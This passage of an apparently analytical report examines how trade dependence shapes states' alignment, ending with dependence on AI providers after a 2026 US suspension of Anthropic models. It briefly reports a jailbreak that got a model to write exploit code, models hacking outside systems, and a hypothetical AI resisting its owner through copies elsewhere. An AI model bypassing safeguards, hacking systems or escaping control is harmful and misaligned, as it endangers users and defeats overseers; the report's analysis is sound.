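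Dependence had a clearer effect on sanctions. When the EU cut several Russian banks off from the SWIFT payment messaging system in March 2022, it spared Gazprombank, which handled payments for gas. Europe's energy purchases helped pay for Russia's war even as Europe acted against Russia. By early April, according to the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, the EU had paid Russia €35 billion for energy since the invasion and given Ukraine €1 billion for arms.

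Germany and most of its neighbours were also rich and had NATO's protection, so the gas case is weak evidence about what a poorer state without allies would do if its main supplier invaded a neighbour.

### Reliance on American gas

The United States supplied 58 per cent of the EU's LNG imports in 2025, enough to meet about a quarter of EU gas demand, according to ACER's *Analysis of the European LNG market developments* (2026). In the winter of 2025-2026, American LNG made up about 30 per cent of all EU gas imports, according to ACER's *Key developments in European gas wholesale markets (winter 2025-2026)*. That is still well below Russia's share in 2021.

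American gas is easier to replace than Russian pipeline gas was, because LNG terminals can receive tankers from any exporter. Many private companies sell American gas, whereas Gazprom controlled Russia's pipeline exports. But Europe can replace American gas only if other exporters have gas to spare. ACER estimated that if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for all of 2026, the world would have 27 billion cubic metres less LNG than in 2025, nearly a fifth of what the EU imported that year. An American threat to restrict exports would be much more serious during such a shortage.

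The American government has already included gas in its trade bargaining. In July 2025 the EU said it would buy $750 billion of American energy over three years, as part of a deal that limited American tariffs on European goods. Private companies, rather than the EU, buy the gas, so the EU probably cannot keep this promise. Most EU members also rely on the United States for defence against Russia, so a serious dispute with it would put their security at risk as well as their gas supply.

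## Statistical evidence on trade dependence and alignment

Most of the states in the historical cases attract attention because a great power pressed them or attacked their neighbours. Statistical studies also include the many countries that trade with a great power for years without incident, so in principle they can show whether countries that depend more on a partner's trade generally side with that partner more.

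Friendly countries trade more with each other anyway, so a simple comparison of trade and votes cannot show that trade dependence causes alignment. If the countries that trade most with China also vote with it at the United Nations, trade may have influenced their votes, China may have steered trade towards governments that were already friendly, or something else may have produced both the trade and the votes. *What Friends Are Made Of* (Strüver, 2012) compared votes from 1990 to 2008 and found that countries with political systems like China's tended to vote with it. An authoritarian government may oppose a resolution on human rights because it fears being the subject of the next one, regardless of who buys its exports.

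### Measuring alignment and dependence

Researchers usually measure alignment by votes in the UN General Assembly, where almost every country votes on the same questions dozens of times a year. Most countries vote yes most of the time, so the more careful studies adjust for the agreement that would arise by chance. Suppose two countries each vote yes on 90 per cent of resolutions and no on the rest. They would agree about 82 per cent of the time even if their votes were unrelated. If they agree 91 per cent of the time, they are halfway between 82 and 100, and their score is 0.5.

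UN General Assembly votes are a weak sign of where a state would stand in a war, since most of the resolutions are not binding. The Philippines has long voted with China more often than with the United States, although it is an American ally and disputes territory with China. Developing countries, including China, tend to vote together on matters such as disarmament and economic development.

Formal alliances are serious commitments, but they change so rarely that researchers have little to compare. Some studies instead measure alignment using lists of strategic rivals, meaning pairs of states whose leaders saw each other as threats or competitors. Others use speeches, or a government's stated position on a question that one power cares about.

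The simplest measure of dependence is a partner's share of a country's trade. As Ross's figures for Japan illustrated, this share doesn't show how large the trade is relative to the whole economy, so some researchers divide trade by GDP instead. More recent studies use a model of world trade to estimate how much a country's income depends on each partner.

### Trade with China and support for its positions

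In 2013, the political scientists Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps published a study of African and Latin American countries between 1992 and 2006. They looked at resolutions on human rights, which China consistently opposes, so any change in a country's agreement with China had to come from that country. In *No Strings Attached?* (The Diplomat, 2013), they describe how countries with growing Chinese trade began to abstain on or vote against resolutions they would normally have supported. They found this even in Costa Rica, which has a long record of promoting human rights.

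According to The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade*, each 1 per cent increase in trade with China went with 0.02 per cent more agreement. At that rate, a country that doubled its trade would agree with China only 1 or 2 per cent more. The effect was larger where the trade mattered more to the partner, and a typical rise in its importance went with 12 per cent more agreement. Trade with China reached 25 per cent of Angola's GDP in 2006, for example, while Angola mattered far less to China. Flores-Macías and Kreps thought this asymmetry could influence votes even if China did not plan to use it, much as Hirschman believed of ordinary trade between large and small countries. They also cautioned that such votes may reveal little about a country's allegiance.

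In *Buying Influence?*, Kastner (2016) recorded which governments supported China's positions on Taiwan, Tibet and its status as a market economy, instead of using UN votes. Market economy status is a commercial matter, since a country that does not grant it can more easily put high duties on Chinese goods that it considers unfairly cheap. Countries that depended more on Chinese trade were more likely to grant the status, but the evidence on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous. An earlier study by Kastner (2010) found no systematic link on any of the three issues.

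Wagner's argument could explain the difference between the commercial and political questions. He expected a dependent weak state to give the stronger one better terms of trade instead of political obedience, and recognising China as a market economy is a way of giving it better terms.

A later study, *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad?* (Wang, Pearson and Kastner, 2023), examined responses to China's treatment of Hong Kong and of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Countries with closer economic ties to China criticised it less, but these ties mattered less than how democratic and how developed the countries were. Southeast Asian governments are similarly discreet about their maritime disputes, since keeping quiet is easier for a government than openly taking China's side.

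### African states that moved towards the United States

*Power Plays and Balancing Acts* (Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2020) covers 50 African states from 1971 to 2013. It compares each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as location or colonial history. It measures alignment by votes and by the speeches governments give at the UN every September. A computer program scored each African speech from −1 (China) to +1 (the United States) by comparing its words with those in the American and Chinese speeches of the same year.

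The table shows what their main estimates imply for a country whose share of trade with China rises by 10 percentage points. That is a large rise, since the median African state did 11 per cent of its trade with China in 2013.

| Measure of alignment | Expected change |
|---|---|
| All General Assembly votes | No clear change |
| Votes on human rights | 2.2 percentage points more agreement with China |
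| Votes on which China and the United States differed | 4.3 percentage points less agreement with China |
| Speeches | 0.04 closer to the United States, on a scale two points long |

African states with more Chinese trade also voted more often with the United States on resolutions that the State Department had listed as important. Carmody and colleagues conclude that African governments were playing the two powers off against each other. They call this balancing, but this report treats it as hedging because the governments neither armed themselves nor sought allies against China. On human rights, these governments had their own reasons to resist outside interference, a position China shared.

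The effects are small, and the speech measure is crude because two governments can use the same words to argue opposite things. A more serious problem is that Chinese trade grew across most of Africa in the same years, and the main model has no separate control for each year, only one for the period after the Cold War. The estimated effect of Chinese trade could therefore reflect another cause, such as a shift in the kinds of resolution that came to a vote. Carmody and colleagues report that their results held up when they allowed for the possibility that foreign policy had influenced trade.

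### Using China's opening and cheaper flights to isolate cause

Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020), in *International Friends and Enemies*, tried harder to separate cause from effect. They measured dependence differently, by how much a country's real income rises when a partner becomes more productive. The effect is usually positive, because the partner buys more and sells more cheaply. It can also be negative, often between countries that export the same raw materials, such as Chile and South Africa. For a typical pair of countries, a 10 per cent rise in one's productivity raises the other's income by only about 0.01 per cent.

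To test whether this exposure changes politics, Kleinman and colleagues needed changes in exposure that politics had not caused. They used China's market reforms after 1978, which Chinese leaders made for domestic reasons but which affected some countries much more than others, depending on what each country already traded and with whom. From the pattern of world trade in 1980, they calculated how each country's exposure would have changed if China's productivity had doubled and nothing else had happened. They checked whether the countries with the largest predicted increases had moved closer to China in UN votes by 2010.

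Countries whose actual exposure grew more did tend to move closer to China. Among 119 countries, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ) in actual exposure went with an increase of 0.26 standard deviations in alignment with China. In a ranking of 100 countries by how far they moved towards China, a country in the middle would be about 10 places higher if its exposure had grown by more than that of about 84 of the others, instead of by an average amount. This assumes that the changes follow a bell curve. The estimate based on predicted exposure is more than twice as large, equivalent to a rise of over 20 places. However, changes in actual exposure account for only about 5 per cent of the differences in how far countries moved.

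Air freight provided another test. Sending goods by air cost about a tenth as much in 2004 as in 1955, but some pairs of countries benefited more than others. A ship from Japan to Germany must go around southern Asia, while an aircraft can take a much shorter route. Between Britain and the United States, ships and aircraft travel roughly the same distance. Cheaper air freight should therefore have increased trade more between Japan and Germany than between Britain and the United States. This difference results from geography rather than from governments' foreign policies.

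Using data from 1970 to 2012, Kleinman and colleagues found that pairs of countries whose exposure grew for this reason also voted more alike. The effect was smaller than in the Chinese case, about four places in a ranking of 100. These pairs were less likely to be strategic rivals and more likely to be allies.

This is the best evidence that economic ties can cause political alignment, but it fits only part of Hirschman's theory. In the model behind the study, a country supports its partner because it profits when the partner grows, not because it fears that the partner will stop trading. This motive is closer to Schweller's bandwagoning for profit than to the influence effect, and the data cannot distinguish between the two. The findings on alliances also do not extend to China's rise, because too few countries made or broke alliances with China in those years to allow a comparison.

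### A measure of trade power

Ernest Liu and David Yang, the economists who wrote *International Power*, tried to measure the power to threaten a stoppage. They combined two of Hirschman's conditions, a supplier's large share of a country's imports and the difficulty of getting the goods elsewhere. Economists express that difficulty through a trade elasticity, which is high when buyers can easily switch to another country's version of a product. The measure divides each import share by the elasticity for that kind of good and adds up the results:

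dependence of A on B = sum over all goods of (share of A's imports ÷ elasticity)

B's power over A is A's dependence on B minus B's dependence on A.

Suppose machinery from B makes up a tenth of A's imports, with an elasticity of 2, and clothing from B makes up another tenth, with an elasticity of 5. A's dependence on B is 0.1/2 + 0.1/5 = 0.07. Machinery contributes more than twice as much to this total as clothing, although A spends the same on both. If B gets 2 per cent of its imports from A, all of it clothing, B's dependence on A is 0.02/5 = 0.004, and B's power over A is the difference, 0.066.

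By this measure, China gained power over most countries between 2000 and 2021, and in most cases it has more than expected for the size of its economy. Its power is especially large over neighbours such as Vietnam and India, and over countries in East Africa and South America. The United States has less power than expected for the size of its economy almost everywhere. Its power is greatest in the Americas and over allies such as Japan and Australia. For most of the period, China had some power over the United States, despite having a smaller economy.

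Liu and Yang then tested whether such power affects diplomacy. They counted events such as visits, negotiations and requests for cooperation, using a database compiled automatically from news reports, and left out violent and military events. When the imbalance of power between two countries rose by one standard deviation, the number of events increased by 38 per cent the following year, or roughly five more for the average pair, which had about 14 a year. The result held after they accounted for the two countries' total trade and difference in GDP.

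They also dealt with the possibility that politics had caused the change in trade. They predicted one country's power over a second from what the second had imported before 2000 and what the first later exported to the rest of the world. If Thailand bought a lot of machinery in the 1990s and Japan's machinery exports to everyone else then grew, they would predict more Japanese power over Thailand, regardless of how the two governments got on. Greater predicted power was also associated with more contact.

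Hirschman would have expected this, since he thought the dependent side would pay close attention to the relationship. But more meetings do not show that the dependent side complied more. Liu and Yang did not measure who got what they wanted, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks. Their main measure also covers only imports, because in their model a government threatens to withhold its exports. Refusing to buy would do the other side no harm in the model, because its producers have not yet committed any labour to making the goods. This assumption fits rare earths better than Bulgarian tobacco or Australian lobster. Measures based on exports gave similar results, partly because one country's exports are another's imports.

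### How politics changes trade

Liu and Yang's other main finding is that politics also affects trade. They looked at close elections that changed a country's foreign relations, such as Donald Trump's victory in 2016, which worsened US relations with China. When an election in one country damaged its relations with another, the second country tended to increase its trade power over the first, mostly by importing less from it. If the two countries' alignment fell by one standard deviation, this power rose from the middle of the range to about the 85th percentile.

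States often become less dependent on each other's trade after a dispute. In a simple comparison, their low trade would look like what freed them to oppose each other, when it is actually a result of their opposition. Lithuania would be misread this way if one measured its exports to China only in 2022.

Governments also reward useful partners with trade. *The Geoeconomics of Imports* (Chen and Wu, 2026) compares countries that won a two-year seat on the UN Security Council with countries that declared themselves candidates but were never elected. The Council's resolutions, unlike most of the General Assembly's, bind every UN member. Countries within each region largely take turns filling its seats, so trade with the United States has little to do with who wins one.

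Publicly traded American companies bought about 16 per cent more from a country after it joined the council, or roughly $100 million more a year. Comparable rich countries did not increase their imports. The extra American purchases were mostly of goods that the country was relatively bad at producing, which makes an ordinary commercial explanation unlikely. They came mainly from countries that were neither close to the United States nor firmly opposed to it. The increase was partly due to the American government lowering duties on these countries' goods. It was also larger among firms that lobbied on matters overseen by senators who also sat on the Foreign Relations Committee.

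Countries that gained more from these purchases voted more often with the United States on the council. Chen and Wu cannot rule out that Washington rewarded countries after they voted. Either way, the pattern looks more like the bargain Wagner described, in which the strong state pays for a concession, than like fear of a stoppage. Such payments do not always secure a vote. Chile held a seat in 2003 and would not support the invasion of Iraq, but the United States still signed a free trade agreement with it that June.

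### Why the findings disagree

Findings differ partly because studies examine different issues. Trade with China is associated with support for China on human rights and market economy status, where many governments have their own reasons to agree or the favour is itself commercial. The association is weaker or reversed when a vote means choosing between China and the United States. A study of human rights votes alone will therefore find more Chinese influence than a study of all votes.

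The results also depend on how dependence is measured. Carmody and colleagues used China's share of each country's trade and found no effect on General Assembly votes as a whole, while Kleinman and colleagues used exposure to Chinese growth and found a clear effect. These findings conflict less than they seem to. When Kleinman and colleagues included growth in trade with China alongside exposure, countries whose trade with China had grown more were, if anything, slightly less aligned with it. A country can trade heavily with China in goods it could easily buy or sell elsewhere, and under Hirschman's theory such trade would not give China much influence.

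### Balancing under a severe threat

None of these studies tests whether trade dependence makes a state less likely to join a coalition against a power that seriously threatens it. Kleinman and colleagues come closest, but their data cover alliances with the trading partner. A state that never allies with China may still refuse to ally against it, and the data would not show that refusal.

The averages in these studies also come mostly from pairs of countries that have no reason to fear each other. The alliance data contain almost 800,000 observations, one for each pair of countries in each year, and most are pairs such as Belgium and Paraguay. Even if an effect is real on average, it could be absent or much larger among the few states that face a dangerous neighbour.

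Theory does not settle which is more likely. Wagner's reasoning suggests that trade should matter less as the threat grows. In Crescenzi's model, a state is more willing to give in when its enemy is stronger and less willing when the demand is larger, and a severe threat usually involves both.

A proper test would need many states that faced similar threats but depended on the threatening power's trade to different degrees, for reasons unrelated to politics, and would record which of them armed or found allies. Such cases are hard to find because severe threats are rare and, as Ross found, the threatening power is often also the main customer. The six states that traded with Germany before 1941 are about the closest historical example, but they are far too few for statistical analysis.

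## Dependence on a dominant AI provider

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both off for every customer that evening, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. Hirschman wrote about goods such as grain and tobacco, but governments and companies now buy much of their AI as a service that runs on the seller's computers. A state that relies on such a service may hesitate to oppose whoever can turn it off, just as Bulgaria had reason to fear losing its German customers.

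### The suspension and its reasons

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which has strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to hold the models back.

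The order relied on export controls, the laws that let a government restrict sales of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The United States had used them mostly on chips and computing equipment. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the replies stopped at 9:59 p.m.

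According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence.

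Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity researchers also complained that the ban was hampering defensive work, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

Access returned in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for foreign organisations. After weeks of negotiation, the European Union had obtained an offer of access to Mythos in early June but lost it within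 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for releasing future models, and report malicious use. The Commerce Department said it could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

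### The controls that followed

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary scheme under which developers show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of users at the government's request, and it got permission for a general release in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that, after what happened to Anthropic, such requests are voluntary in name only. The administration completed a framework for these releases in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

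Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. In late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving the institute unreleased models, arguing that the United States should test American systems first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The administration soon reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

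### Leverage over allies or a hasty safety measure

Some European lawmakers said the suspension had revealed an American "kill switch". RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the United States can cut allies off from a frontier model overnight. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, warned in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires".

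*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that these fears are overblown. Reiners describes the order as a hasty response to a reported jailbreak, using the only tool the administration had. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could find less self-destructive ways than ordering some of the country's most profitable companies to stop serving customers.

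Reiners seems to be right about the motive. Washington demanded nothing from any foreign government in June, so the suspension was not economic coercion, which means stopping trade to change another state's policy. The suspension also shut out American customers, and Anthropic made the concessions. But in Hirschman's theory, the power to interrupt trade gives a state influence whatever its motive. After June, foreign customers knew that the American government could cut them off within hours without a new law.

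The request about Britain's institute is better evidence for what allies fear, because it singled out a foreign government. But it too came without a demand and lasted only a few weeks.

Chatham House calls the American approach volatile. Volatility may frighten allies, but it also makes threats less useful. If a government might lose access even after making concessions, it has less reason to make them and more reason to look for another supplier. The EU's most senior digital official asked for guarantees of access when the EU joined an American-led technology supply group in June, but received none. Reiners thinks Washington should offer guarantees because fear of a cut-off is driving Europeans towards alternatives.

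### How hard AI is to do without or replace

Under Hirschman's theory, a supplier gains influence if its customers would find its product hard to do without and hard to buy elsewhere. How hard AI is to do without depends greatly on the task. A ministry that uses AI to summarise letters can go back to reading them, although this takes longer. A team that uses a frontier model to protect a power grid from hackers may have no good alternative, because, according to Anthropic, only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws.

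The June suspension is a poor test of how much customers would suffer if they lost access to a provider's AI. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it. Anthropic's other models also kept working. The error message Willison received told him to use one of them, the older Opus 4.8, so he lost only whatever advantages Fable 5 had over that model.

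Customers of one AI developer can usually find a similar service from another. The Center for American Progress considers three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to be clearly in the lead, and their best models were close in ability by late 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic because the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026), OpenAI stepped in within hours.

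A customer can sign a contract with a new AI provider faster than it can move its work there. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies affected by the suspension in June to find every program that used the models, including those that reached them through another supplier's software. Before switching, they also had to check that the substitute complied with their data rules, promises to customers and industry regulations. A shop could probably do this in a day, but a hospital or an air force might need months of testing.

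The other substitute is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that Singapore's national AI programme builds on them. Reiners considers the leading Chinese models comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run.

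A lag of several months matters little for most office work, since offices were recently doing the same work with models of that quality. It matters more in cyber defence, where the attacker may have the newer model. RUSI notes that some open models have nearly caught up on tests of hacking ability, but closed models are still better at the hardest attacks.

### A dominant firm and a dominant home government

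A state that relies on Anthropic alone can protect itself against Anthropic by also signing a contract with Google, but this doesn't protect it against the US government, which can use export controls on both companies. If a state divided its purchases equally among the three leading American firms, it would score about 58 on Hirschman's index of concentration when each firm is counted as a separate supplier, but 100, the maximum, when suppliers are grouped by the government that can stop their service.

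Chinese companies are no more independent of their government. Gupta points out that a Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the state's security services. But China can't recall a model someone has already downloaded. It could stop publishing new ones, and the old ones would gradually fall behind.

Running an open-weight model also takes a lot of computing power. Gupta cites an estimate that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's supply, and says that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. A government that rents American servers to run Qwen still depends on an American company. To be safe from both the American and Chinese governments, it needs the model and enough chips to run it in a building it controls.

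Some states also have something the United States needs. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs) that other powers can now apply economic pressure too. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that produce the most advanced chips. Such leverage protects a state only if it is willing to withhold the goods, as with Sweden's wartime iron ore.

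### How AI services differ from goods

Customers can't stockpile an AI service the way Germany could store gas. Other services can't be stockpiled either, such as the hotel rooms in Seoul that Chinese tourists stopped booking. But a downloaded model is in one respect better than a stockpile, because using it doesn't use it up. The work a model has already done, such as writing software or repairing flaws, also remains after the service stops.

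The speed of a cut-off is a more serious difference. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany had about half a year to fill its gas stores before direct deliveries stopped, while Anthropic's customers had less than five hours to prepare. However, a government that can stop a service quickly can also restore it quickly, and a customer with a second system already running can switch just as fast. The June order also couldn't be limited to foreigners, because Anthropic couldn't separate them from Americans. A foreign ministry with its own contract would be much easier to single out.

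The provider may also be able to see what its customers are doing. It could learn what a defence ministry is planning, whereas a gas company learns how much gas a country burns. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) studied the power a state gains from controlling the central points of international networks, through which most money or information passes. The state can use these points to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs legal authority over the companies at those points and domestic institutions that can give them the necessary orders.

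In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could both gather information from the system banks use to send one another payment messages and cut countries off from it. With the internet, the United States could gather information but had no institution that could order companies to cut another country off. The June suspension shows that export controls can now be used to order companies to cut a country off from AI models.

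The US government also has ways to gather information through American AI companies. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to investigate misuse, and it has promised to report malicious activity to the government. The CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. None of this shows that the US government reads its allies' requests to AI models, and companies would lose customers if it did so openly. But a government secretly negotiating an alliance against the United States would be foolish to draft its proposals on an American service. It could avoid this risk by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

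A provider can also change the service without stopping it. Gupta warns of a "soft kill switch", in which the provider slows answers, lowers accuracy or withdraws the best version. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries could receive different versions of the same American systems. Arms sellers have long done something similar. According to Gupta, France would not give India the source code for important systems in its Rafale fighters, so India needs French permission to add its own weapons.

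Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with covert limits on its abilities, then dropped them a day later, on 10 June, when AI researchers and developers accused the company of secret sabotage (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Customers can guard against hidden changes by testing the service regularly. These tests would probably catch a general decline in quality, but they might miss a change that affected only a few subjects, such as questions about one country's air defences.

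Customers may lose the skills to work without AI. If a ministry lets its translators and analysts go, it can't rehire them all as soon as the service stops. Romania took a similar risk in 1939 when it promised to grow the crops that Germany wanted. Lost skills matter much less if the ministry can switch to another model, because staff would use the new model in much the same way. How quickly people lose these skills is uncertain, since few offices have relied heavily on AI for more than a couple of years.

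### Relying on a provider for the means of balancing

A state that uses foreign AI to plan operations, defend its networks or guide its weapons could lose part of its defence just when it needed it, if the supplier cut off access. Losing the German market, by contrast, would have made Bulgaria poorer but would not by itself have disabled its guns. An AI supplier can weaken the other state even without changing its government's mind, as China can by restricting rare earth exports to Japan.

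Suppliers of other technologies have already withheld their services. In 2022 Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore, because Elon Musk, whose company runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there. In 2026, during a war involving Iran, the American company Planet Labs stopped publishing satellite images of the country and the area around it at the White House's request. Gupta, who recounts both cases, adds that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in the same war, so an enemy can also interrupt a service.

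Gupta also considers a border war between two states that use the same AI or cloud provider. The company could decide the outcome by serving only one side, and no treaty requires it to stay neutral or to give notice.

States that import weapons have always faced some of this risk. Romania and Yugoslavia lost their Czechoslovak suppliers in 1939 but kept the guns they had already bought, which would work until they needed spare parts. An army loses an AI service as soon as the provider cuts it off, unless it has its own copy of the model. Dependence on foreign AI is therefore most dangerous for forces that have given up their older methods.

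### The cost of a cut-off with and without a substitute

Suppose a government gains $1.2 billion a year by using AI instead of people for some official work. One foreign provider supplies 80 per cent of that benefit, or $960 million. The government pays the provider $50 million a year, which is 0.1 per cent of the provider's $50 billion revenue. These shares are even more lopsided than those for Bulgaria and Germany in 1938.

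Suppose next that the service stops and the government needs a month to switch to whatever alternative it has ready. The table shows the government's losses in the first year, in millions of dollars.

| What the government has ready | First month, no service | Loss of quality in the next 11 months | Other costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second provider that gives 95 per cent of the benefit | 80 | 44 | 26 for testing | 150 |
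| An open-weight model on its own computers that gives 80 per cent | 80 | 176 | 44 for testing and equipment | 300 |
| Nothing | 80 | 880 | 240 for lost skills | 1,200 |

The trade shares and the provider's loss of $50 million a year are the same in every row, but the government loses eight times as much when it has no substitute as when it has a second provider.

Suppose the provider's home government demands that the state give up a defence agreement that is worth $500 million a year to the state. A government with no replacement ready would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. A government with an open-weight model ready would refuse. A government with only a second provider would be safe if that provider were in a different country, but if both providers were American, it could lose both and end up in the last row of the table.

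Wagner objected that the stronger side would already have used its advantage to get a better price. Here it has not, because competition among the three American firms keeps prices down. The government pays $50 million for something that brings it $960 million, and Washington could eliminate that gain with an export control.

The example also assumes that the work is spread evenly over the year. If the cut-off came at the start of a three-week war, a substitute that took a month to set up would be useless. Armed forces need a substitute that is already running and that they have practised with.

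### States for which balancing would fail

A state that uses American AI to arm itself against China or Russia can still balance against them as long as Washington approves. It relies on American models much as it relies on American aircraft or troops, and it risks its protector disagreeing about a particular operation or changing its policy altogether. After the failed attack in Crimea, Ukraine could still fight Russia, but not everywhere it chose.

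Balancing against the United States itself would be much harder. Dependence on AI would make it fail if all of these assumptions held:

- The state's defence would be much weaker without a frontier model.
- Every supplier of a good enough model was subject to American orders.
- The state had no adequate model running on computers it controlled.
- It could not deter a cut-off by withholding something the United States needed.

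In late 2026 the second assumption comes close to holding only for the most demanding tasks, such as finding new software flaws. For most other official work, Chinese open-weight models are good enough to make it false. Whether the third holds depends largely on how well the state has prepared, although a poor state may not be able to afford the computers. AI dependence alone is therefore unlikely to stop a rich, well-prepared state from opposing the United States. It could stop a poor one that had moved its cyber defence to an American service and had no backup.

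These conclusions could change quickly. If the leading American models pulled years ahead of the open-weight ones, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, many more states would have no adequate substitute.

### Firms that depend on a provider

A company can resist a supplier by developing its own technology, using several suppliers or going to court, though it can't balance militarily as a state can. Most firms that buy AI can do at least one of these, because three leading developers want their business. Resistance would fail if a firm's whole product relied on features that only one model had, or if the firm would run out of money before it could switch.

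Firms have much less protection against the government of the country where their supplier is based. Microsoft has promised its European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services, according to RUSI. A court case might eventually restore service, but Anthropic's customers lost access the same evening.

Anthropic's position shows how far a government can push even a very large company. Investors valued it at $965 billion in May. It sued after the Pentagon labelled it a risk to military supply chains, and one court temporarily blocked the government while another declined to. But it obeyed the export order at once, then offered the government computing power, staff for joint research and earlier access to its models. Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that open hostility from the administration could have spoiled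 the sale. A company with fewer lawyers and less money would presumably have given way sooner.

### Rival developers and AI systems

AI developers who use a competitor's model to write code or run experiments help fund a firm they are trying to overtake. The covert limits on Fable 5 showed that such a firm can restrict what researchers and developers do with its model. Such restrictions alone would rarely stop them, because they can switch to another leading model or an open-weight one. A firm's control over access would matter more if AI came to do most AI research and one firm kept its best model to itself, because the others would fall further behind with every new version.

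Rivals that rent computing power are more exposed, because no developer can train or run a large model without chips. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop foreign companies from getting round existing controls by renting chips in third countries.

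Chinese developers can still use chips at home, including Chinese-made ones, so the rule will probably slow them rather than stop them. A developer in a small country has no chips at home to fall back on. It could not compete if it rented all its computing power from companies that answered to one government, and that government wanted to protect its own developers.

An AI system that acted for its own purposes would be the most dependent of all, because it cannot run without computing power, while a state without AI is only poorer or less secure. It could resist the owner of its computers only if it had a copy running elsewhere, or if people who controlled other computers were willing to help it. If one company or government controlled every large data centre, it would have neither option. Most people would presumably want to keep an AI system this dependent, especially after the incidents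 in 2026 in which models hacked into outside systems.

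## Diversification and strategic autonomy programmes

Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to act on its own decisions without a foreign power being able to stop it by withholding something essential. No state has this autonomy for everything it buys, but a government can reduce its dependence before a dispute begins by finding more suppliers, producing at home, building stockpiles, or controlling something the other side needs.

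### Four ways to reduce dependence

A bargaining model in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) helps to compare these methods. Let L₁ be the political pressure on the threatened government if trade stops, and L₂ the pressure on the government that stops it. The two then settle on a concession worth

½ (L₁ − L₂).

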